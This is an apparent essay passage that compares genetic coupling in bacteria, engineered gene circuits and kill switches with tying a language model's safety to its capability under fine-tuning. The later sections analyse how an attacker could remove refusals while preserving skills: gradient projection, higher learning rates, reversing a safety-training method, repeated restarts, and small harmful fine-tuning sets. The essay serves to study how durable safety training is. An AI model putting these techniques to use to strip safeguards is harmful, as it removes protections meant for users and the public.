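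The results were more favourable to pleiotropy in an earlier simulation by Frénoy and colleagues, where cooperation lasted longer when its genes had more links to metabolic genes. Dos Santos and colleagues aren't certain why the results differ, but suggest that some of the links in that simulation, which came from overlapping genes, were hard to break, or that 2,000 generations were too few to break them.

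Real bacteria have also evolved ways to escape the coupling. Gurney, Azimi and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial quorum sensing in Pseudomonas aeruginosa allows for novel cheating strategies*, moved *P. aeruginosa* back and forth between food that required public goods and food that required private ones. A strain evolved that made its protein-digesting enzymes in response to only one quorum-sensing signal, whereas its ancestor had responded to two together. The new strain cheated but kept the private trait, and it outcompeted its ancestor.

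In a longer test of the coupling between casein and adenosine, Smalley, Schaefer and colleagues (2022) grew five populations on both foods for 160 days, or about 1,000 generations (*Evolution of the Quorum Sensing Regulon in Cooperating Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*). They tested 100 cells from each population at intervals and found no cheats on day 5 or day 50. By day 80, cheats had appeared in two of the five populations. They suspect that mutations had switched on the gene for Nuh without LasR, but they did not examine those two populations.

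In two of the populations where cheats had not appeared, the number of genes under quorum-sensing control had fallen, from 193 to 73 in one and from 148 to 108 in the other, mostly because the cells had stopped using genes that didn't help on this diet. But the gene for Nuh had left quorum-sensing control because it was now highly active whether or not the signal was present. These measurements came from cells grown in a different broth. If the same was true on casein and adenosine, the coupling had largely gone from these populations too, and it is unclear why cheats had not yet appeared.

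Breaking the link may itself benefit a cell. Quorum sensing switches on Nuh only when cells are crowded, but a solitary cell could also feed on adenosine. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, point out that a cell with separate control of Nuh could make it whenever it was useful. In their model, linked cooperation resists cheats as long as cells gain more from the private benefit than they lose by cooperating. But cells with separate control outcompete and replace linked cooperators, and cheats can then invade.

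If coupling safety to capability made a language model slightly worse at a customer's task, fine-tuning the model on that task might weaken the coupling, even if nobody was trying to remove the model's safety.

Schuster and colleagues doubt that the link evolved to control cheats at all. Adenosine may just be most common where cells are crowded, a possibility that Bruger and Waters (2015) also raise in *Sharing the sandbox*. Dos Santos and colleagues likewise think that traits in bacteria are most likely linked because cells need both in the same conditions and can control them more efficiently together. They consider *dimA* a better candidate for a link that mutation can't break, because one gene seems to control both traits. Yet cooperation in the slime mould may not need this protection, since relatedness among the cells that form a stalk and its spores averages 0.98.

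### When escape gains too little

A cell could also keep the whole control system and lose only one product that takes a lot of energy to make. *P. aeruginosa* makes elastase, one of its main protein-digesting enzymes, from a gene called *lasB*. Pleiotropy does not prevent the loss of elastase, because a cell with a broken *lasB* would still have LasR and therefore Nuh.

In *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation*, Mitri and Foster (2016) tested whether such a mutant would have any advantage. They mixed normal bacteria with mutants that lacked either *lasB* or the gene for LasR, and compared their growth over 48 hours. Mutants without LasR outgrew the normal bacteria, both on food that was already digested and on food that included a protein the cells needed elastase to digest. Mutants without *lasB* did no better than normal bacteria on either food. Without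 normal bacteria, neither mutant could make much use of the undigested protein.

Mitri and Foster reproduced these results with a mathematical model in which losing *lasB* raised the growth rate by only 0.2%, compared with 10% for losing LasR. They argue that this protects cooperation because a cell can gain a lot only by losing the regulator, and then it loses its private goods too. A cell that loses a single public good keeps its private goods but gains almost nothing. Consistent with this, biologists have rarely found *lasB* mutants in nature.

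However, mutants without LasR are common, especially in the lungs of people with long-term cystic fibrosis, where the bacteria probably don't need the genes that LasR controls. Coupling cooperation to a private trait protects cooperation only where the private trait is useful.

A two-day experiment also can't show that a very small advantage doesn't matter. If losing *lasB* does raise the growth rate by 0.2%, and the mutants always have normal neighbours to supply the enzyme, they would go from 1% of a large population to 99% in about 6,600 generations, which is not long on an evolutionary timescale.

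The argument also leaves out the escape that Smalley and colleagues suspect occurred in their populations. A cell that first gains separate control of Nuh and then loses LasR gets the full 10% and keeps its access to adenosine. Mitri and Foster did not test a mutant like this. Their argument therefore works best where the private traits are numerous or hard to control separately.

How well pleiotropic protection carries over to language models depends on who fine-tunes them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiology reports gains little or nothing from removing the model's refusals, so even a weak coupling might preserve them. An attacker, whose whole purpose is to remove the refusals, gains a lot from doing so.

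### Groups that last longer

In dos Santos and colleagues' simulations, pleiotropy delayed the cheats but did not save cooperation. A successful cheat takes two mutations to arise from a linked cooperator, but only one from an unlinked cooperator. Patches with more linked cooperators therefore had fewer cheats at the end of their 10 generations and grew better. Where relatedness and the benefit of cooperation were both high, linked cooperators became more common than unlinked ones. The effect was weak because cheats were rare and had little time to do damage. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that cooperation can favour pleiotropy, rather than pleiotropy favouring cooperation.

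*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* (Bentley et al., 2022) argues that pleiotropy protects cooperation much more strongly when groups last longer. In the paper's model, a group starts from one cell, grows to about 200 cells, and then stays that size as new cells replace those that die. Mutations disable a given trait about once in 10,000 cell divisions. The strength of the coupling is the chance that a mutation disabling either the cooperative or the private trait also disables the other.

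Cheats made up a quarter of the average group by about day 25 without a coupling, and by about day 40 with a coupling of one-half. With a full coupling, they did not reach a quarter within the 50 simulated days, even though mutations could also destroy the coupling.

They then let an unlimited number of such groups compete. Groups died sooner as cheats spread through them, so groups with the coupling lived longer and founded more new groups. The coupling spread along with cooperation, sometimes in conditions where cooperation almost disappeared without the coupling. This happened even when the coupling made groups work slightly less well. The coupling began to matter in groups that produced only 5,000 to 10,000 cells over their lifetime, far fewer than the 10 billion that a single bacterial colony can contain.

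The two models disagree mainly because their groups last for different lengths of time, not because of mutation, which can break the link in both. In dos Santos and colleagues' simulations, all the cells mix after 10 generations, and most patches never have enough cheats to suffer badly. Bentley and colleagues let groups live much longer, so a delay of a few weeks can determine whether a group reproduces before it fails. When Bentley and colleagues lengthened the growth phase in dos Santos and colleagues' model, pleiotropy increased cooperation there too.

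The models also treat groups differently. Dos Santos and colleagues count only the offspring of individual cells, so a patch does well when its cells multiply. In Bentley and colleagues' model, groups themselves reproduce and die, depending on how many of their cells still cooperate. That model suits an animal or a dense bacterial colony better than loose cells that mix often.

When Bentley and colleagues reduced relatedness to nearly zero, neither cooperation nor pleiotropy evolved. All the groups then contained much the same mixture of cells, so no group lasted longer because of the coupling, and cheats outcompeted cooperators within every group. In both models, a breakable link can help preserve a trait only if something else already favours that trait.

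Competition between groups has no equivalent for a model with published weights, because an attacker who breaks the coupling keeps the resulting model and can share copies of it. A company that hosts fine-tuned models could imitate that competition by testing them regularly, withdrawing any that have become unsafe, and starting again from those that are still safe.

Bentley and colleagues think the best natural evidence for their account comes from cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body. Many mutations that would free a cell to multiply also kill it or stop it dividing. For example, losing the gene whose loss causes the eye cancer retinoblastoma can make a cell destroy itself, and an overactive *ras* gene can permanently stop a cell dividing. Tumours still arise when further mutations disable these responses, but an animal that reproduces before this happens still passes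 the coupling on intact.

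## Has deliberate coupling lasted in engineered organisms?

Genetic engineers often need a cell to keep a gene that slows its growth, but natural selection removes such genes. One remedy is to tie the gene to another that the cell needs to survive. The best couplings of this kind have kept growth-slowing genes working for more than 100 generations, while similar genes without protection failed within 20 to 50. But in most of the experiments, some cells eventually lost the growth-slowing gene and kept the essential one.

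### Why inserted genes disappear

An inserted gene takes raw materials and ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) that the cell could have used to grow. Engineers call this burden. Eventually a copying error disables the gene in some cell, and that cell's descendants grow faster and take over, much as cheats do among cooperating bacteria.

Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, describe a set of genes inserted into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that stopped working in fewer than 20 generations. Each time, cells had lost the DNA between two similar stretches of the insert. Making the two stretches different blocked this most common way of losing the genes and more than doubled the time they lasted, but cells still gained an advantage by losing them.

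Coupling is meant to remove that gain. The simplest way is to give the engineered gene and a gene the cell needs the same promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* (Byrom and Darlington, 2025) describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which one promoter controlled both a fluorescent protein and resistance to an antibiotic. The bacteria kept the promoter because they would have lost their resistance without it, but mutations could still damage the site where ribosomes attach.

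A coupling therefore blocks mutations that destroy the essential gene along with the costly one, because cells that carry them die or grow poorly. Cells can still lose the costly gene's function through a mutation that silences that gene alone.

### Two genes in one stretch of DNA

Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so the same DNA can encode two different proteins, depending on where reading starts. For example, THECATATE becomes THE CAT ATE from the first letter and HEC ATA TE from the second. Some viruses have genes that overlap like this. In 2019, Tomasz Blazejewski, Hsing-I Ho and Harris Wang deliberately merged pairs of genes (Columbia University, *Designer proteins come with built in safeguards*). When they merged a gene with an essential one, far fewer single-letter changes were possible in the shared region. They did not test whether a burdensome gene would last longer if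 merged.

In *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo* (2021), Decrulle, Frénoy and colleagues measured how many mutations a looser overlap blocks. Their harmful gene, *galK*, turns a certain modified sugar into a poison, so *E. coli* cells that lose the gene survive on that sugar. The essential gene gave resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. Ribosomes started reading at a point inside *galK* and continued into the resistance gene, and the overlap covered 41% of *galK*. Adding or deleting one DNA letter in the overlap would usually garble both proteins, but replacing one letter with another would often damage only *galK*.

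The researchers let the bacteria multiply for about 28 generations without the sugar or the antibiotic, then counted the cells that had lost *galK* and checked how many still resisted kanamycin. Compared with bacteria in which the two genes shared only a promoter, the overlap blocked 24% of the mutations that disabled *galK*, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In a strain with faulty DNA repair, which adds and deletes DNA letters more often, the overlap blocked 72%. The strength of a coupling therefore depends on both its design and which mutations are common.

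Decrulle and colleagues calculated from the 72% figure that the burdensome gene would last four to five times as long. But this is the time until the first mutation that the overlap doesn't block, which may be very short in a large population. If cells without the overlap lost the gene once in every million divisions, a culture of a billion cells would produce about 1,000 such mutants per generation, and the overlap would reduce that to about 280.

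A coupling can be useful even if it doesn't block most possible mutations. The review *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes a merged gene in which only 13% of mutations slowed growth more than tenfold. The merged gene still lasted over 150 generations, compared with 50 for the same gene on its own.

### A toxin inside an essential gene

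Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, ran a longer test in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas protegens*. They put the gene for a toxin inside *ilvA*, a gene the bacteria needed to make the amino acid isoleucine. The cells made an antitoxin as long as a certain chemical was present. To find out how many cells had escaped the toxin, the team put samples on plates without the chemical and counted the survivors.

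Adding isoleucine to the food switched the coupling off, because the cells then had no need for *ilvA*. In ten lineages grown with isoleucine, escaped cells reached 10% of the population after about 22 generations on average. They took about 37 generations to reach 10% when the toxin gene was not merged with *ilvA*, so sharing DNA gave no protection by itself. Without isoleucine, seven of ten lineages reached 10% by about generation 113, and the other three still had very few escaped cells after 132 generations.

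The team then sequenced the inserted DNA of one colony from each lineage. Every colony grown with isoleucine had large deletions that disabled both genes. None of those grown without it did, so the coupling had blocked the most common kind of escape. But three of the colonies grown without isoleucine had lost the whole toxin gene and could still make isoleucine, because the toxin gene lay in a part of *ilvA* that this species can manage without. Chlebek and colleagues suggest placing such genes in or near a more critical part of the essential gene.

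A mutation that coupling normally blocks can also persist if something else supplies what the cell has lost. Chlebek and colleagues suspect that some cells without either gene survived for a while on isoleucine from their neighbours. Likewise, if an attacker could connect a language model to a calculator, the model's loss of arithmetic would matter little to them.

### Two proteins from one transcript

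Merging two genes is difficult because both proteins have to work. In *AI-directed gene fusing prolongs the evolutionary half-life of synthetic gene circuits*, Menuhin-Gruman, Arbel-Groissman and colleagues (2025) placed the genes end to end instead. In baker's yeast, they put the gene for human proinsulin, which is used to make insulin, in front of an essential gene. The cell copied both into a single transcript and translated it into one long protein. A mutation that stopped translation partway through proinsulin would therefore also stop the cell from making the essential protein.

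After 30 days, or about 105 generations, one fused strain still made about 70% as much proinsulin as at the start. A strain with unfused proinsulin made 7% and had lost most of the gene and its promoter.

If a cell with this design makes more of the essential protein than it needs, a mutation can still reduce the output of both proteins without doing the cell much harm. Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues reduced this excess by putting a leaky stop signal between the genes. Most ribosomes stopped after making proinsulin, and the few that continued made barely enough of the essential protein. The best version kept 85% of its output after 50 days, compared with 15% for the same fusion without the stop signal.

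But the results varied between experiments. If the fusion without the stop signal had declined as slowly as in the first experiment, it would have kept about 55% of its output after 50 days. The choice of essential gene also matters. In an earlier test, the team fused a fluorescent protein to ten different genes. Only one fusion was significantly more stable than the unfused protein, and one such result in ten could easily occur by chance.

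### Kill switches

A kill switch is a set of genes that kills an engineered microbe outside its intended conditions, for example after it leaves a patient's gut. The switch produces a little toxin even when it is off, so cells that disable it grow faster and selection favors them. According to Stirling (2020), most earlier kill switches either stopped working within days or had no data on how long they lasted.

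In 2017, Finn Stirling and colleagues published two kill switches for *E. coli* that were meant to last. One kills the cell in the cold. The other kills it if it loses a second set of engineered genes, which couples those genes to survival. In both, the cell steadily makes a little antitoxin, enough to neutralise the small amount of toxin that leaks out while the toxin gene is switched off, but not a full dose.

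The team could not predict the right balance between toxin and antitoxin, so for the second design they varied the DNA that controls both, giving 3,072 possible combinations. They screened for cells that grew and died when they should. Only one of the candidates they selected stopped working during 140 generations of growth. The cold-activated switch also lasted at least 140 generations, and after ten days in the gut, fewer than 1 in 100,000 cells escaped it.

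Stirling argues that a kill switch can last even if it slightly reduces fitness. Bacteria mostly pass on their genomes whole, so when the cell with the largest advantage takes over, all its genes spread with it. If one cell gains a 5% advantage from an unrelated mutation and another gains 1% by disabling the switch, the descendants of the first will usually take over, and they will still have the switch. But 140 generations is too short to test this if the switch reduces fitness only very slightly. With an advantage of 1% per generation, cells without the switch would increase only from 1 in a million to about 4 in a million.

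Another approach is to build in redundant components. *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes* describes switches that combine redundancy with other protections, and a post about the work, *The eternal enemy of bioengineers*, reports that they were stable for at least four weeks.

Foo, Uruthirapathy and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut*, used a safeguard enzyme that destroys a piece of engineered DNA at 18 °C or below, such as when the bacteria leave the body. They overlapped the enzyme's gene with one that protects the cell from a toxin the cell itself makes, so a mutation that ruins both genes kills the cell.

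At first, the overlap reduced escapes only about tenfold, from roughly 1 in 100,000 cells to 1 in a million. Most escapes happened when a mobile piece of DNA inserted itself into the safeguard gene, and 59 of 75 such insertions fell in the part that the overlap did not cover. Foo and colleagues then changed the sequence at the most common insertion site. Escapes became rarer still, but 28 of the next 30 insertions were at the enzyme's cutting site in the DNA it was supposed to destroy. Each time the team blocked the main escape route, most of the remaining escapes came through another.

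The coupling was also loose, because the cells made more of the protective protein than they needed. Raising the amount of toxin four- to fivefold reduced the escape rate to about 1 in 10 billion in the laboratory. The rate was higher in the mouse gut, between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. The extra toxin also slowed the bacteria's growth.

### A stronger link or a lighter burden

Strengthening a coupling leaves fewer mutations open, while lowering the gene's burden reduces the advantage a cell gains from each open mutation. Lowering the burden can matter more in a large population. Suppose 1 cell in a million has already lost the gene through an open mutation, and such cells leave 10% more offspring per generation than other cells. Ignoring new mutations, they will make up half the population in about 145 generations. A coupling that blocks 90% of the mutations would reduce their starting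 share to 1 in 10 million and delay this by only about 25 generations. Cutting their advantage to 1% instead would delay it by more than 1,200 generations.

| Advantage of losing the gene | Generations with no mutations blocked | With 90% blocked | With 99.9% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per generation | 145 | 170 | 220 |
| 1% per generation | 1,390 | 1,620 | 2,080 |

Blocking mutations helps more in a small population, where the first unblocked mutation may take a long time to appear. If a mutation normally arose every 100 generations, blocking 90% of them would extend the average wait to 1,000 generations.

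The two can work together, as they did in Chlebek and colleagues' bacteria. In the seven lineages where the sequenced colony still had a working toxin gene, mutations had reduced the activity of the merged genes. When the team put three of these altered versions into fresh cells, the cells outgrew the original strain by a factor of 37 to 51 in 13 generations, an advantage of about a third per generation.

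They then grew one of the three versions for about 132 more generations, in ten lineages with isoleucine and ten without. Escaped cells never exceeded 1 in 10,000, even in the lineages with isoleucine, which no longer needed *ilvA*. The coupling had blocked the large deletions long enough for a milder mutation to spread and reduce the burden, after which the toxin gene lasted without the coupling. However, the cells made less toxin, so the toxin took longer to stop their growth.

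Reducing a gene's output is an easy way to make the gene last longer, so Byrom and Darlington compared designs that started with the same output. In their computer model, the best designs made the gene last more than three times as long without coupling it to an essential gene. One effective design lowered the gene's output whenever the cell grew slowly, which reduced the advantage of losing the gene.

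Similarly, a developer could make a language model's safety less of a burden on ordinary customers by training the model not to refuse harmless questions, but this would not deter an attacker.

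## Does fine-tuning follow the same mathematics as selection?

In one small step of fine-tuning, the change in each of a model's behaviours follows an equation of the same form as Lande's, with a table called the tangent kernel in place of the G-matrix. Over many steps, fine-tuning and selection diverge, and most of the differences make a coupling easier to break in a model than in an animal.

### One small step

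Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much some quantity would rise if that weight rose slightly. The algorithm calculates the gradient of the training objective, the score that training is meant to raise, and changes every weight in proportion:

Δw = η∇U

Here *w* is the list of weights, *U* is the objective, ∇U is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

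Any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights also has a gradient. One example is the average log-probability that a model refuses a set of harmful requests. A small change in the weights alters this behaviour by the dot product of its gradient and the weight change, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the objective depends on the weights only through a set of behaviours *z*. Its gradient is then the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by a number β for how steeply the objective rises with that behaviour. Combining these facts gives:

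Δz = ηKβ

K is the tangent kernel, and its entry for any two behaviours is the dot product of their gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it for a network's outputs as K = JJᵀ, where each row of J is the gradient of one output. The name comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

The G-matrix has a similar structure. Let each row of J now list how strongly each gene affects one trait, and let C contain the variances and covariances of the genes in the population. If the genes' effects are additive, then G = JCJᵀ. So ηK is the G-matrix of an imaginary population of models whose weights vary independently, each with variance η.

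| Breeding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Trait averages | Measured behaviours of one model |
| Genes | Weights |
| G-matrix | Tangent kernel times the learning rate |
| Genetic correlation | Cosine of the angle between two behaviours' gradients |
| Selection gradient, β | How steeply the objective rises with each behaviour |
| Generation | Training step |

The cosine is the dot product of two gradients divided by both their lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1, like a correlation.

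The mathematics needs some extra terms for language models because these models turn raw scores into probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how training on one example changes another prediction. It has three factors: the push from the training example, the kernel, and a conversion from scores to log-probabilities. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, since each later token also depends on the ones before it.

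### A law that covers both

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits selection and most training algorithms into one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ stands for whatever is changing, such as trait averages or weights. The force, *f*, is the slope of performance. The metric, M, sets how far a given force moves θ in each direction. The bias, *b*, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

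Frank starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into a part due to some members leaving more copies than others and a part due to changes in the members themselves. The first part gives Lande's equation, with the covariance matrix of the traits as M. If the population shrinks towards a single point, the slopes measured across its members become ordinary gradients, and the equation describes one set of weights.

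In plain gradient descent, the metric M scales all directions equally. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the step for each weight and adds momentum. Frank points out that evolution sets the metric in nature, while in training someone chooses it.

With a metric M on the weights, the kernel becomes JMJᵀ, so the correlation between a model's safety and its capability depends partly on the training method. An attacker can try several methods, or train only some of the weights, and use whichever approach best separates safety from capability. A breeder, by contrast, has to work with the G-matrix of her animals unless she can bring in others.

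Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and says explicitly that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Since the law can describe almost any learning process, its fit to both fine-tuning and selection is not evidence that couplings last equally long in both.

### Holding capability still

The example of the light, long-legged mice carries over to a model with only two weights. Let the gradient of capability be (1, 0), so that only the first weight affects it, and let the gradient of safety be (0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8.

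An attacker who pushes against safety with a strength of 1 and ignores capability changes the first weight by −0.8η and the second by −0.6η. Safety falls by η and capability by 0.8η. If the attacker also rewards capability with a strength of 0.8, only the second weight changes, again by −0.6η. That weight affects safety but not capability, so capability stays the same and safety falls by 0.36η. This is 36% of the fall in safety when the attacker ignores capability, the same percentage as for the mice.

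Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use this calculation for the opposite purpose, to make models safer without making them less capable. They calculate gradients on small sets of general tasks, remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along these task gradients, and train on the remainder. They recalculate the task gradients periodically because these change during training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average gain over a range of safety and general tests from 34.0% to 42.7%. The method doesn't depend on whether training raises or lowers safety, so an attacker could reverse the sign of the safety gradient.

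The attacker in the example could also recover the lost speed by making the learning rate 2.8 times higher. A breeder can select harder only by breeding from fewer animals, which soon reaches a limit. A better measure of the attacker's difficulty is how far the weights have to move. To lower safety by a given amount without changing capability, they must move 1/√(1 − *r*²) times as far as they would without the correlation, where *r* is the cosine. That is 1.7 times as far when *r* is 0.8 and 7.1 times as far when it is 0.99.

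The equation holds only near the starting weights, so fine-tuning that moves the weights far from there may damage skills that the equation predicts will be unharmed. A strong coupling might therefore make an attacker lose some capability after all, but finding out how much would take experiments.

### One model instead of a population

Once selection has used up the genetic differences in a population, further change depends on new mutations, and a rare one may take thousands of generations to appear. Fine-tuning has no such wait, because the algorithm recalculates the gradient at every step and can make changes that no model has ever had. This is a strong reason to doubt that a coupling between safety and capability would last under fine-tuning.

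Selection among random mutations can still produce change in the same direction on average. Suppose a parent has two offspring with small mutations, equally likely in every direction, and the fitter one is more likely to survive. The expected change from parent to survivor then points along the gradient of fitness. But in a model with a billion weights, a typical random mutation has only about 1/32,000 of its length along any chosen direction, so progress is slow and noisy.

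Gradients also let a trainer see a conflict between two goals before taking a step. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for the user's task and for safety opposed each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a formula that removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. A breeder can do something similar by scoring animals on two traits, but she can choose only among the animals she has.

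Reinforcement learning is closer to selection than supervised fine-tuning is, because it rewards answers that the model itself produces. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, reinforcement learning can reward compliance only in those rare cases. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the compliant answer and raises its probability directly. In a model where one weight controls the choice, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the weight initially moves 1,000 times faster under supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The ten harmful examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety supplied compliant answers in this way.

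### Billions of weights

The kernel, like the G-matrix, can stop change permanently only if it is singular. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if the kernel is positive definite, moving the weights can correct any combination of errors on the training examples.

A model with billions of weights leaves a lot of room to change safety while preserving capability. If an attacker wants to preserve scores on 20 tests, the gradients of those scores span at most 20 directions. Fine-tuning can then change safety without changing the scores, unless safety's gradient lies exactly within that span. An attacker who had to preserve every possible output would have no such freedom, but no attacker needs to preserve them all.

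Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, compares the connections between genes that regulate one another to a neural network's weights. Frank writes that when there are far more of these than a task requires, many different settings perform equally well on past tasks but may behave differently on new ones. If some of those settings are safe and others aren't, fine-tuning could move a model from a safe setting to an unsafe one without a loss of skill. This application is only a conjecture, since Frank's article is about how evolution finds general solutions.

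In a model with many weights, a correlation between gradients can be statistically real but too small to offer much protection. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a model's safety-trained weights back to its pretrained weights. The cosine over all the weights was about 0.006, even where there were significant correlations. In a billion dimensions, that is about 200 times larger than chance would typically produce. But if the cosine between safety and capability were that small, holding capability constant would slow the loss of safety by less than one part in 20,000.

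### Breeder or nature?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would be disastrous, compare training with natural selection. Evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, yet people use contraception, so training a model to behave a certain way may not give it the corresponding goal. Critics reply that developers are more like dog breeders, because they choose both the environment and what to reward, and thousands of years of breeding have made dogs fairly reliable companions. Some critics add that training resembles human learning more than it resembles natural selection or breeding, because gradient descent makes many precise adjustments within a single system.

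Lande's equation takes the same form whoever does the selecting, so for couplings this dispute is mainly about β, the selection gradient. In the wild, an animal that loses any useful ability leaves fewer offspring. A breeder protects only the traits she measures, and a fine-tuner similarly protects only the skills they test. This favours the coupling a little, since removing safety could do lasting damage to skills the attacker never tests.

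Most of the other things a trainer can do favour the attacker. An attacker can save the weights before each attempt, return to them if the model gets worse, run many attempts from the same starting point with different data or learning rates, and keep only the most successful one. A breeder can keep a reserve flock to start again from, but each new attempt takes generations.

Gradient descent has no recombination, but this makes little difference because it can already change any weight without changing its neighbours. Trainers can also blend two models by averaging their weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested blends of two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on the same tasks by a different method, and found that the blends performed about as well as the two copies or better.

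### A kernel that changes

Breeders' predictions fail when selection changes the G-matrix. The tangent kernel also changes during training, because every gradient depends on the current weights. In theory, the kernel stays constant if the network is infinitely wide. Researchers have tried to find out when real, finite networks behave almost like infinitely wide ones.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 14 language tasks. When a task was presented as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model did in pretraining, fine-tuning often but not always behaved as if the kernel were fixed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for moving away from the original weights and derived a limit on how far the model could then depart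 from the fixed-kernel prediction. An attacker has no reason to accept such a penalty, which also kept the model from learning its task well when it was too strong.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the kernel may not have to stay exactly constant. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the kernel in a small image classifier as relatively stable, but the push from the training examples as changing over time.

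These results concern influence in general, not the specific entry for safety and capability, which could change faster than the rest. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that curvature can bend the training path towards weights that matter for safety, even if the path started at right angles to them. A changing kernel could also strengthen a coupling. So a cosine measured before fine-tuning is most useful for predicting the early part of a run, and an attacker who trains for longer can exploit any later weakening.

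### Fine-tuning by mutation and selection

Some researchers now fine-tune language models by a method much closer to evolution. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied it to models with billions of weights. In each round, the algorithm makes about 30 copies of the model, adds a small random change to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model by a weighted average of the random changes:

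Δw = (α/N) ΣZᵢεᵢ

*N* is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random change to copy *i*, Zᵢ is how far its score lies above or below average, and α is the step size. When the changes are small, this update moves the model along the gradient on average, although nobody calculates the gradient.

Hoy and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, on a model with 4 billion weights. After 300 rounds, evolution strategies did slightly better on all four tasks. On an arithmetic game called Countdown, for example, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 78.6% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. But in a separate run that trained on the tasks one after another, evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did.

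Nearly all this extra movement was a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, nothing cancels the random changes, and they add up to an expected squared distance of α²Td/N after *T* rounds with *d* weights. With Hoy and colleagues' settings, this formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds, and they measured 87.3. Genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population, also builds up over generations and is weaker in larger populations.

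A model can tolerate a lot of this drift. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, estimate that a model with 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement, and still improves. But the tolerance has limits. After training on four tasks in turn, Hoy and colleagues' model had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, while the GRPO version had risen to 78.3%. But evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that a smaller model's score on an older test of common sense kept falling after its score on the new task had levelled off, eventually by about 10%, while the older test's score stayed stable with GRPO.

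This suggests that a safety trait nobody scores would drift at random under evolution strategies. Gradient descent changes such a trait only if the trait's gradient overlaps with the task's. This is one reason safety is more durable in ordinary fine-tuning than the comparison with evolution would suggest. This is an inference, because these experiments tested reasoning and general abilities, not refusals.

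Dailey and colleagues also found that, for much of a training run, all 30 copies can be worse than the original model even though their weighted average is better. Random changes of that size nearly always do harm, but some do less harm than others, and averaging keeps what the better copies have in common while canceling most of the noise. When the researchers instead used only the best copy's change in each round, scaled down to the usual step size, the model improved less. Bacteria that reproduce by dividing can't average their mutations this way. Sexual populations come closer, because recombination brings together gene versions from many parents.

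The same kind of random change can be used to estimate a model's G-matrix. For very small changes, the correlation between their effects on two behaviours equals the cosine of the angle between the behaviours' gradients. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) made 500 random changes to each of several models and ranked the results on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The average correlation between tasks was weaker in larger models, where a change that helped with one task often hurt another. If safety followed the same pattern, it would be easier to separate from any one skill in a larger model.

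That conclusion would be premature, because some of the apparent specialisation may reflect how a model words or formats its answers. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing any weights. They made versions of a model by adding a fixed random preference for some tokens over others to its output, kept the versions that did best on a small test set, and had them vote on each answer. This raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out real specialists among the altered weights.

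### How much carries over

The mathematics of a single step of selection applies fully to fine-tuning, including the slowdown of 1 − *r*² and the difference between a correlation of 0.99 and one of exactly 1. The only requirements are a smooth model and a small step.

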